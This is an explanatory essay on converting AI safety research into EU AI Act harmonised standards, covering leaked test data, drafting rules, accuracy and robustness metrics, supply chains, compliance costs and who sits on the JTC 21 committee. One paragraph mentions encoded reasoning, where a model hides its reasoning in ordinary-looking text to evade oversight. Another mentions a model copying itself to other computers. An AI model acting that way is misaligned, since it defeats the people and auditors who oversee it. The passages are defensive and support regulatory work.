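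None of these entries specifies when a company has to act. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote them to be "descriptive without being prescriptive", so that a committee can decide what a measure is separately from when to use it. This is sensible because experts from rival companies can probably agree more easily on what a leaked test is than on who must pay to look for one.

The catalogue also labels some measures "Experimental", because researchers consider them unfinished or know little about their drawbacks. Other entries record problems that a measure can cause. For example, one entry covers adversarial training, which teaches a model to handle inputs designed to fool it, and the next covers how such training can eventually make the model less robust.

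Committees may copy the entries without naming the source, since the Lab placed them in the public domain. The Lab also paraphrased the research so that other people's copyright would not restrict copying.

### What became of the entries

Outsiders cannot easily trace a sentence from the catalogue into a European standard. Copying requires no attribution, and committee experts are not allowed to reveal the contents of working drafts, according to the guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025).

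This kind of material appears in the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, where examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to take up about five pages of Annex A. The main text requires providers to identify hazards, but the annex is informative, so they don't have to consider any particular example.

JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", which resembles the checklists the Lab planned to contribute. Portail Qualité still listed the report as under development in July 2026. Technical reports provide information and do not contain requirements, so this checklist will not bind anyone either.

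One reason is that the Lab wrote its catalogue for general-purpose AI, while the standards the Commission requested cover high-risk systems. Many entries apply to both, but a committee working on recruitment software has little reason to include an entry about a model that copies itself to other computers.

### The rules that a clause has to satisfy

Hallensleben (2025), who has chaired JTC 21, contrasted the good practice described in ISO/IEC 42001 with the measurable and enforceable requirements the AI Act needs. ISO/IEC's drafting rules, which CEN and CENELEC use in nearly the same form, help produce such requirements. The invented clauses below, about a robot arm, illustrate the four rules that matter most here.

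| Rule | Clause that breaks it | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement must be verifiable | The arm shall stop sufficiently fast. | The arm shall stop within 0.5 seconds after someone presses the stop button. |
| State performance rather than design where possible | The arm shall have a steel disc brake. | The arm shall stop within 0.5 seconds after someone presses the stop button. |
| Use "shall" only for requirements | The button shall preferably be red. | The button should be red. |
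| Do not restate the law | The manufacturer shall comply with the Machinery Regulation. | Leave the clause out. |

A company that invents a better brake can use it under a performance requirement but not under a requirement for steel discs. Drafters write test procedures as direct commands, such as "Switch on the recorder", an example from the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC's rules. ISO also advises drafters to remove technical and textual ambiguities.

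A performance requirement is useful only if someone can measure the performance. ISO/IEC's rules do not let drafters specify a product's lifetime unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for the test. By the same reasoning, a committee should not require that a model never deceive its users until a test can verify that it meets the requirement.

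Drafting a harmonised standard takes extra work because the standard has to cover legal requirements but is not allowed to restate them. For example, prEN 18228 takes several definitions from the AI Act but changes "may" to "can", because "may" marks a permission in a standard. It also leaves out part of the Act's definition of real-world testing, because that text refers to specific parts of the Act.

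### From leaked test questions to a clause

The catalogue's entry on leaked tests describes a real problem. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a leading benchmark of how well AI models fix software faults. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

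A leak can also change a decision about safety. Suppose the company with the triage software tests it on 1,000 urgent cases and it misses 40, or 4%. The company later discovers that 300 of those cases were also in the training data:

| Test cases | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| New to the software | 700 | 37 | 5.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

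New patients resemble the 700 cases, so 5.3% is the better estimate. With 2,000 urgent patients a year and nurses who correct half of the errors, the expected number of serious harms from missed cases rises from 4 to 5.3, which is still below the company's limit of 6. But adding 2 harms from false alarms and 0.5 from outages brings the total to 7.8, above the overall limit of 7. The leak had lowered that total to 6.5, so the company would have released the software.

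**A first attempt.** A drafter might begin with this clause, which, like all the clauses in this example, is only an illustration and does not come from any standard:

> The provider shall ensure that test data is free from contamination.

An auditor could not check this clause, even though the word "shall" makes it look like a requirement. The clause does not define contamination, so one auditor might look only for identical records, while another might also count a second visit by the same patient. It does not specify which training data the provider has to search. If the software is based on another company's model, the provider may never have seen most of its training data. "Free from" also allows no tolerance, so a single duplicate among a million records would be a breach, and nobody could prove there were none.

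**A second attempt.** The drafter could make the clause much more precise:

> The provider shall remove from the test every case that shares 13 consecutive words with the training data.

An auditor can check this with a simple program. But the clause prescribes a method instead of a result, so a company with a better search method would still have to use this one. The method is also poor. It would miss a translated or reworded case, and it would remove many that should stay, because doctors use the same standard phrases in thousands of records.

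**A third attempt.** It helps to divide the content into requirements, a piece of guidance and a record:

| Type | Illustrative wording | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Before reporting a test result, the provider shall search the training data it holds for the test cases and their answers, and shall calculate the result without the cases it finds. | Repeat the calculation |
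| Requirement | The search method shall find all of at least 60 altered copies of test cases that a person outside the development team has hidden in a copy of the training data. | Hide new copies and repeat the search |
| Guidance | If another company trained the underlying model, the provider should also use test cases written after that training ended. | Ask about it, but not refuse conformity over it |
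| Record | The provider shall record the versions of the test and training data, the search method, the cases removed, the results with and without them, and any training data it could not search. | Compare the record with the files |

The second requirement sets a level of performance but doesn't specify the method. The number 60 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If a search method missed 5% of altered copies, its chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a method that misses 5% or more will rarely pass, provided the hidden copies resemble real leaks.

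Under these clauses, the triage company would have to report the 5.3% miss rate and keep the 4% figure in its records. The result of the smaller test is less certain because it had only 700 cases. The true miss rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.9%, so the company may want to collect more cases before it decides anything.

The revised clauses still have a serious gap. A provider that builds on another company's model usually has only its own fine-tuning data, so its search will miss any leak in the original training. The requirement had to be limited to the data the provider has, because an auditor cannot hold a provider to a search it is unable to do. The guidance partly fills the gap, but it is voluntary.

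OpenAI's statement also described tests that reject correct solutions, a fault that a clause about leaks would not correct. Such tests make a model look worse than it is, while leaked problems make it look better, so correcting only the leaks could leave the score too low. The committee would need another clause on checking the test itself, for example by having experts review a random sample of the answers it rejected.

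### Answering the comments

The clauses would then have to get through the committee. Pouget and colleagues explain that national bodies often send conflicting comments on a draft, so the working group has to find a compromise or reject some comments. A country whose comment is rejected may vote against the standard.

Suppose one national body wants the search to cover translations into every official EU language, while another objects that small companies cannot afford this. The working group might require the search only for languages the company sells its product in, and recommend it for the others. That would be a reasonable compromise because it would keep most of the protection.

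A worse compromise would be to delete the test with 60 hidden copies because it is new and a few companies dislike it. Companies would still have to search their training data, but a search that finds almost nothing would satisfy the standard. The clause would look nearly the same to a reader who had not followed the discussion.

The working group can also leave out a topic that proves very controversial. According to Pouget and colleagues, the standard may then not cover everything the Commission requested. Companies would have to work out for themselves how to comply with the part of the law that the standard leaves out, without a presumption of conformity.

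### Three other ways to convert guidance

Other groups have started from existing frameworks, from large collections of advice or from the text of the law:

| Project | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile, version 1.1 (January 2025) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance for developers of general-purpose models, with nine high-priority steps |
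| CSET framework (September 2025) | More than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports | One combined framework |
| Legal-text study (September 2026) | 111 statements from Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act | 87 requirements and 40 risk sources |

**Adapting a general framework.** Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley adapted NIST's general AI framework for large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). They kept NIST's four headings and added guidance under each. Where NIST asks organisations to determine their risk tolerance, for example, the researchers ask developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. They also tried the guidance retrospectively on new models and published a separate document linking it to standards and laws.

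The nine high-priority steps are the minimum that Barrett and colleagues expect of a developer. They include using risk management results when deciding whether to proceed, looking for dangerous capabilities with adversarial testing, and tracking important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. A developer can use this advice immediately, but much of it could not serve as a requirement. For example, the profile recommends risk controls "as appropriate", which is too vague for an auditor to decide objectively whether a developer has complied. The AI Standards Lab planned to convert relevant sections of the profile's first version into contributions for JTC 21, which would have meant rewriting such phrases.

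*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, addresses the problem that organisations have too much advice. It reduces more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports to a single framework that also includes existing safety and security practices. The reports contained about 135 recommendations each on average, more than most small organisations could read and compare.

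A combined list saves a lot of work, but merging similar recommendations can remove useful differences. Suppose one group recommends testing for bias before release, another recommends it every three months, and a third only after the training data changes. An editor could merge these into "test regularly for bias". All three groups would probably agree with this, but a company would no longer know when to test.

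**Extracting risks from the law.** Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, started with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They divided the text into single statements, using an engineering standard that breaks a requirement into parts such as a condition, a subject, a verb, an action and a constraint. This gave them 111 candidates. They then removed:

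- 4 statements from Article 8, which only tells providers to meet the articles that follow;
- 7 permissions marked by "may";
- 6 statements about the Commission, assessors or the Act itself;
- 7 statements that only introduced other requirements.

Four raters sorted the remaining 87 requirements. They classified 27 as directly addressing a risk specific to AI, 40 as requiring a process and 20 as requiring documents. They put all 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, in the process category. The raters also named the risk source behind any requirement they thought was about AI risk. Two researchers merged these 107 labels into a list of 40 risk sources, including unrepresentative data, automation bias and data poisoning.

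The procedure for extracting the 87 requirements is easy to repeat, but sorting them took judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how closely their four raters agreed. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for requirements about AI risk, the category that matters most for the list. All four raters were AI specialists from the same institution, so lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently.

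None of the 40 risk sources is about leaked test questions. The list also does not explicitly cover differences between training data and real use, or unexpected new behaviour in a model. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the list is a minimum starting point, since Article 9 covers more risks than the Act names. A company that used the list as a complete checklist could miss the leak in the triage example, even though the leak affects how well the company has estimated its risk.

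### Cautions that disappear along the way

Each of these conversions makes the material easier to use but removes some information a careful reader would want. The evidence for a measure is usually a matter of degree, whereas a company either meets a requirement or does not. Differences of degree can also be lost in sorting, as they were when raters put the AI Act's requirements into categories. Each vote counted for 0.33, 0.66 or 1, depending on the rater's confidence. If three unsure raters had put a requirement under AI risk and one confident rater had put it under process, process would have won by 1 to 0.99. The totals of 27, 40 and 20 do not show which decisions were that close.

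Standards have no verb equivalent to the catalogue's "Experimental" label. A committee might use "should" for an unproven measure, but under the drafting rules "should" marks an option as particularly suitable, so a reader could easily assume that the measure works. "May" would be too weak. The committee could explain the weak evidence in a note, but a company looking for its obligations will probably search for "shall" and skip the notes.

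Research findings also depend on conditions that a short clause can omit. A robustness certificate is a proof that a model will withstand attacks up to a certain strength. According to the catalogue, current methods can certify a model only against certain changes to the pixels of an image. If a clause required a certificate for every AI system, the maker of a text chatbot could not obtain one, and a company with an image classifier might conclude that its product was protected against all attacks.

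The finding about leaked tests also depends on the type of test. A leaked accuracy test makes a model look safer than it is. But if questions about cyberattacks leak into a model's training data, the model will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add safeguards it does not need. A committee might reasonably require a strict search for leaks of accuracy tests and a simpler one for leaks of dangerous-capability tests. A single clause for both would be shorter but would make some companies spend money searching for the less harmful error.

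Measures without an agreed test are the hardest to convert into requirements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that NIST considered shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standardisation, but thought that techniques for explaining a model's behaviour needed more basic research. Gipiškis and colleagues found a general lack of measures for problems in evaluating general-purpose models, and warned that providers might wrongly conclude that they had managed their risks well enough.

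One such problem is encoded reasoning, in which a model hides its reasoning in text that looks ordinary to people. The catalogue suggests paraphrasing the text to remove hidden information, but a committee could not set a pass mark without a reliable way to measure how much remains. The committee could instead follow the Berkeley profile's advice and require the provider to track the risk, record what it has tried and review the record every six months. An auditor could then confirm that the record exists and is up to date, but not that the model has stopped hiding its reasoning.

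## Why is it hard to write guidance that a developer can follow?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is harder for a committee to define than a leaked test question. The requirement applies to every high-risk system, so drafters have to write one standard that can be followed both by developers of software that assesses credit applicants and by developers of software that watches students for signs of cheating during exams.

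### Accuracy for a credit scorer and an exam monitor

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. The Commission's request to the standards bodies uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system performs its intended task. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides judging this into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. The paper opens with a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well across the whole population.

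Loan defaults and cheating are rare too. In these invented figures, each tool judges 10,000 people:

| | Credit scorer | Exam monitor |
|---|---|---|
| People it should flag | 500 who would default | 100 who cheat |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 900 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of a tool that flags nobody | 95% | 99% |
| Recall (share of defaulters or cheats that it finds) | 60% | 80% |
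| Precision (share of flagged people who are defaulters or cheats) | 25% | 14% |

The lender can put a price on both kinds of error. If a bad loan costs it €8,000 and a good one earns €800, it should refuse anyone whose probability of default, *p*, satisfies

p × 8,000 > (1 − p) × 800,

which means refusing anyone with a risk above about 9%. This works only if the probabilities are reliable, so the lender's most important metric is calibration: among applicants to whom the tool assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should default. With the scorer, the lender earns €5.28 million. Approving everyone would be more accurate but would earn only €3.6 million.

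The lender's calculation leaves out the 900 people who would have repaid but did not get a loan. If the lender counted each wrongful refusal as costing the applicant €1,000, the cut-off would rise to about 18%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weighting assumes that one harm can be traded against another, which is controversial when the harms are as different as a death and a wasted appointment.

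Nobody has a similar monetary value for accusing an honest student. A student who cheats undetected gets an unfair mark, but an honest student who is flagged may face a disciplinary hearing. The university's main metric should therefore be the share of honest students that the tool flags, here 5%, followed by recall. Precision is also worth reporting, since 14% means that about six in seven flagged students are honest, but it depends on how common cheating is. If 5% of students cheated instead of 1%, the same tool's precision would be 46%, so a vendor could improve its figure by testing where cheating is common.

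Both tools would fail a 95% accuracy requirement, while two tools that flag nobody would pass. Requiring 50% precision would not work either, because it would stop the lender from refusing people with a one in four chance of default, even though lending to them loses money on average. It would also let the university send as many honest students as cheats to a hearing.

Neither company can easily measure any of this, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the university does not know who cheated unnoticed. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay. The exam company could record volunteers who have been told to cheat, though they may be clumsier than real cheats.

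The Act's documentation rules also require accuracy figures for specific persons or groups. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so the 100 cheats would average two or three per combination, far too few to measure accuracy for each. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) interpret "specific persons" to include individuals. Two credit-scoring models that each make 1,100 mistakes are equally accurate, but if their mistakes affect different people, they disagree on 2,200 applicants. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers look for equally good models and tell the lender which applicants the models disagree on, so that a loan officer can examine those cases. No court has tested their interpretation of the Act.

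The developer still needs to know what result counts as a pass. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) proposes an AI tool for finding gaps in a provider's compliance with the Act. The tool flags a claim such as "better than baseline" as a gap because it contains no absolute threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a uniform threshold cannot work across such different uses, and they expect the accuracy standard to leave the choice to providers. A developer could therefore fail a check for lacking a threshold that no standard will set.

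### The same duty at three levels of detail

A drafter can state a duty as a goal, as a process or as a fixed method. These illustrative clauses apply all three to the exam monitor:

| | Goal | Process | Fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The system shall rarely flag honest students. | The provider shall choose metrics that reflect the harm from each kind of error, set limits before testing and record its reasons. | In a test on 3,000 honest exam sessions and 300 with staged cheating, the system shall flag at most 1% of the honest sessions and at least 70% of the others. |
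| Developer gains | Freedom to use any design and any test | A list of tasks that it can plan and budget for | Certainty about what passes |
| Developer loses | Any idea of when it has done enough | Time spent on records, with no assurance that its limit is acceptable | The option of a better test |
| Auditor gains | Room to object to a bad product | Documents to check | A result to repeat |
| Auditor loses | A basis for objecting that the developer cannot dispute | Grounds to reject a lenient limit | Room to object to a bad product that passes |

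The fixed method leaves the least to argue about, but a tool that only just passed could still flag more honest students than cheats. Among 10,000 students of whom 1% cheat, it would flag 70 cheats and 99 honest students. The standard would therefore have to regulate people as well as software, by forbidding the university from punishing anyone based on a flag alone.

Fixed evaluation methods work for some difficult products. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the European Commission's common specifications for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes Covid-19. These set the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts perform the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds to meet, but they leave the design of the test kit to the manufacturer. A laboratory can usually establish whether a blood sample contains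 HIV, so it can check whether the kit gave the right result. It is harder to check software that detects exam cheating, because someone who looks away from the screen for ten seconds may or may not be cheating.

Committees can also write goals that an auditor can use. CEN's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves a given security goal. This approach is closest to the goal column, but it adds a way to settle disputes.

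For most AI products, committees will probably choose requirements from the process column, because experts can agree on which steps to take without agreeing on a number. A mixture would serve the exam company better. The standard could specify how to measure wrongly flagged students and let each maker set its own limit. Universities could then compare two products directly, even if the makers had set different limits.

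### Would sector standards supply the numbers?

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-4, the draft standard on accuracy, as "not specific to any particular sector". Bisconti and Galisai would keep general standards like this one for methods and evidence, and add a profile for each sector with its own metrics and limits. A profile for hospital triage could, for example, set a minimum recall for a stated range of disease rates. That would avoid the problem with the exam vendor's precision figure, because all developers would have to test under similar conditions.

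This is the best available answer to the problem of writing one text for many products, but some sectors are much better placed to use it. Health care has a British framework for validating AI, BS 30440, and road vehicles have ISO/PAS 8800. Lenders already answer to financial regulators who know what a default costs. Education has little to build on. Education companies interviewed for *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) said they struggled with AI standards because they had no earlier experience of regulation or technical standards.

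Sector profiles also create new gaps. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector's regulator and a digital regulator may each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard. Some products also belong to more than one category. One health care company told Kilian and colleagues that its imaging tools clearly fell under medical device law, but that adding language processing made their legal status unclear.

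Writing standards for particular tasks is an alternative that takes less work. JTC 21 is working on how to evaluate computer vision and language systems. A computer vision document could give the exam company a method for measuring whether its software detects faces equally well in different groups, and a car maker could use the same method. But the method would not establish what result is good enough for either company, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that task-specific documents will specify that.

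### Robustness without an agreed test

A robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. Drafters at least have established metrics to choose from for accuracy, but for robustness they first have to decide which changes count. An exam-monitoring system might wrongly flag 1% of honest students in good light, 4% in dim light and 15% of those with a tic that makes them turn their heads. Its maker could truthfully report that it is robust to different webcams without ever testing it in dim light or on students with tics.

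Kilian and colleagues report that the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers the robustness of neural networks, needs additional guidance with practical metrics, thresholds and methods for particular uses. Older safety standards offer even less guidance. Pouget and Zuhdi note that IEC 61508's part on software recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify it piece by piece as they can traditional code. The European Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail, though that assessment predates the current European drafts.

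Many AI systems also give different answers to the same input. If an exam monitor flags a recording on three runs out of ten, two laboratories could test it honestly and disagree. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. The laboratory fixes the software version and the settings that control randomness, then changes conditions in a controlled way and reports how much the result varies. For the exam monitor, a standard might require the rate of wrongly flagged students to stay below 2% across ten runs and five lighting levels.

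That would make results repeatable, although somebody would still have to choose the lighting levels and remember to include students with tics. Bisconti and Galisai suggest shared libraries of stress tests that experts update regularly. A company could then fail a test for a problem it had never thought of, which is useful, but the library would protect people only from problems already added to it.

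Logging is much easier to specify, since a record either contains the required entries or does not. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging part of the same series went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. The current project on robustness began only in August.

### Instructions that go out of date

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes a free guide to the Act's accuracy requirement, for use until harmonised standards are ready. The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a draft standard on accuracy and robustness. The entry for that draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but its abstract now describes transparency. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, and Part 5 covers robustness. DIN lists both projects as starting on 4 August 2026. A developer who followed the guide's reference to prEN 18229-2 could therefore end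 up with the wrong document.

AESIA can correct a web page in an afternoon, but standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. At that pace, the accuracy standard would arrive in summer 2029, about 20 months after Article 15 starts to apply to credit-scoring and exam-monitoring systems. The drafters may well be faster because they had already worked on accuracy as part of the combined draft, but they would have to save well over a year to finish before Article 15 applies to these systems.

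General wording goes out of date more slowly but leaves the developer guessing. Even a detailed standard can have this problem. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 defines five measurable levels of transparency, so an auditor can determine which one a product has reached. But it does not connect the levels to risk, so the exam company could not use it to decide whether a student should get level two or level four. One of its requirements is a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done, although researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation effective.

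Shorter revision cycles would keep precise instructions current, but companies would struggle to keep up. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they typically need 12 months to comply with a single technical standard, even with outside help. If a committee revised its standard every year, these companies would finish complying with each edition just as the next one came out.

A better arrangement would separate lasting requirements from details that change quickly. The duty to measure how many students are wrongly flagged could stay the same for ten years, while a separate list of lighting conditions, cameras and cheating methods changed every year. Legally, though, a company could not rely on a new list for the presumption of conformity until the Commission had assessed and cited it. The committee could treat the list as guidance, which is quick but not binding, or the Commission could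 promise to assess short updates within a few months.

### When the model and the product come from different companies

The exam monitor's maker probably did not train the underlying model. It may have bought access to a general-purpose model that can interpret video, and written the exam software around it. Knowledge about the product is then spread across three organisations:

| What someone needs to know | Model developer | Exam company | University |
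|---|---|---|---|
| What data the model learned from | Yes | Only from the developer's documents | No |
| How often the tool flags honest students in tests | No | Yes | From the instructions |
| Which students take the exam, and in what conditions | No | Roughly | Yes |
| When the model changes | Yes | Only if the developer announces it | Only if the exam company passes it on |

The Act makes the exam company the provider, so it has to meet Article 15. The university, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, monitor the tool and make sure any input data it controls are suitable. The Act assigns these roles clearly, but Pouget and Zuhdi point out that safety standards typically assume the developer controls the data, the design and the evaluation. The exam company controls only part of each.

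Suppose the model developer releases an update that makes the model better at most tasks but raises the share of honest students whom the exam monitor flags from 1% to 3%. Among 9,900 honest students, 198 more would come under suspicion. The model developer does not test the model on exams, so it has no reason to notice. The exam company tested the old version. The university sees more flags but may conclude that cheating has increased.

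Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no standard way to list what a system depends on, or to divide responsibilities where its parts meet. They mention proposals for an "AI bill of materials", similar to an ingredients list on food. Such a list would show the exam company which model version it was using, but would not oblige anyone to act when the version changed.

Medical device software is a more complete precedent. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer that includes off-the-shelf software must assess its safety, starting with the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and tests. This puts the work on the company that knows how people will use the product, and gives it a good reason to prefer suppliers who document their software well.

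For AI models, the standard would need to set duties for both the developer and those who rely on its model. The developer could announce changes 30 days ahead and keep the old version available for six months. The exam company could repeat its tests before switching, and the university could report any sudden rise in flags. A standard would be especially useful because a company with 15 employees has little chance of negotiating such terms with a large AI laboratory. It would work only if the laboratory adopted it too, but the first standards under the Act are for makers of high-risk systems.

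### What companies report

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that build AI in Europe, with 5 to 4,000 employees. They included Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, and the defence company Helsing. The sample was small and not random, and Kilian has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that tests AI systems. The cost figures are mostly the companies' own estimates, made before the standards existed. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable study of companies trying out the 2026 drafts.

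Companies expected compliance staff to cost about €100,000 a year, and founders or managers expected to spend 10–20% of their time on standards. This is a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

Most companies thought the original deadline of August 2026 was impractical and asked for a transition of at least two years. The postponement to December 2027 gives them about 13 months after the citation of EN 18286, roughly the time they say they need to implement one standard. They will have much less time for the standards still in development.

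Many companies did not know what would count as proof of compliance with the Act. One manufacturer could document its development process but did not know which methods an assessor would accept for validating the system's performance. Companies were particularly unsure about bias tests and robustness. A legal technology start-up could not see how to reconcile the Act's logging rules with professional secrecy laws, which differ between countries.

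Companies also worried about very prescriptive rules. Financial technology firms feared that these would favour established institutions, as they thought earlier payment rules had done. For at least some requirements, Kilian and colleagues recommend standards that set a desired result or performance level and let companies choose how to reach it.

These complaints are compatible. The manufacturer wants to know which test an assessor will accept, and the financial firms want to choose their own design. The medical test specifications satisfy both demands. The interviews cannot settle how strict the threshold should be, because companies that have to meet it are not neutral judges of that.

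### Help for a start-up and for a frontier laboratory

Companies with experience of medical device rules were more confident than the rest. The exam company has probably never dealt with an assessor and needs to see what a finished file looks like. The interviewees asked for guidance based on examples, and an annex with worked examples would probably help more than another general clause.

Companies and auditors may treat an example as a requirement. If an annex described an exam monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest students, many companies would copy the figure, and auditors might start to expect it, although nobody had agreed on it as a limit. Drafters could reduce this risk by comparing two products, such as the credit scorer and the exam monitor, and explaining why each needs a different metric. An example of a file that an assessor should reject, with reasons, would also be useful.

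Making the standards free would save companies little compared with the €100,000 they expected to spend on staff. Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 standards in JTC 21's programme, typically priced at €100 to €300 each, so the whole set would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. Free access still matters to a founder who first wants to find out which standards apply.

Tools that reduce the work would save more. The German standards bodies are developing standards that software can read and partly carry out, which could automate some checks on data and models. A tool like *ComplianceAtlas* could warn the exam company that it had measured its system only in the laboratory or had no monitoring after release. It could also flag a missing threshold, but the company would still have to choose and justify one.

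A shared collection of test recordings might be the most valuable free tool for the exam company. Filming 3,300 exam sessions, with volunteers from many groups, could cost a start-up more than all its other testing. A public authority could pay for the recordings once, keep them secret and test every company's product on them.

A frontier laboratory can afford staff and test data, but many of its duties are new, so it has few precedents to show what they require. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026 by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, is an example of the help it needs. The whole report interprets one of the Code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the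 process works. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist.

A laboratory with thousands of employees can use such a checklist to decide which executive answers for which risk. In a start-up with 12 employees, one person would hold several of the four roles and end up checking their own work, which provides little assurance. The start-up would benefit more from a two-page example and an hour with an outside reviewer. Giving both companies the same guidance would be simpler to administer, but it would be too thin for the laboratory or require more resources than the start-up has.

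## Who writes the standards, and should they decide how much risk is acceptable?

If a standard lets each maker of exam-monitoring software set its own limit on wrongly flagged students, that is the choice of the committee that wrote it. For the AI Act, the committee is JTC 21, and outsiders cannot easily find out whom its members work for. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and under their code of conduct, people who pass on what they heard in meetings are not supposed to reveal who was there unless they have consent.

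### How the committee works

The national bodies that send experts to JTC 21, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, usually charge a membership fee. The experts draft the texts in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. Each national body also has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the country's position, and national delegations take that position to JTC 21 and vote.

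Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation that draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards. The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and several of its sources spoke anonymously.

Working groups decide by consensus, so a text can pass once nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point, even if some members would have preferred another text. This favours people who can attend every meeting. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Companies with an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

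A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." This is only an anecdote, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC, speaking on the record, said she had also seen experts from different countries defend the same company's comments.

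Countries can reject a draft standard that a working group has approved. The group on quality management unanimously approved its draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, according to ETUC. The national bodies then rejected the draft at the enquiry stage.

Experts or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but they have no vote. The European Commission puts the average annual grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, which represents workers. The grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission says the grants mostly offset the organisations' costs, but acknowledges that long procedures still make it hard for them to take part.

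The four organisations do have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they belonged to JTC 21, or whom others described as members. It found 143:

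| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including at least four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM.

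The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. The Commission accepted that industry had the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society was much better represented than in the drafting of standards for other safety laws.

If the committee had exactly 200 members, the count left out 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 worked for them, and 68% if all did. The true share may well be below 55%, because consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and so have more reason than most civil servants to mention JTC 21 there. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

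By contrast, the Commission says a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group sent to members in March 2025 shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gives no response rate, and the results are on a platform that only members and some officials can open. The questionnaire and the earlier count may also classify the same people differently. If self-employed consultants counted as independents, many of the 24 people from consultancies in the original sample might no longer count as industry. Reclassifying all 24 would reduce industry's share of that sample to 38%.

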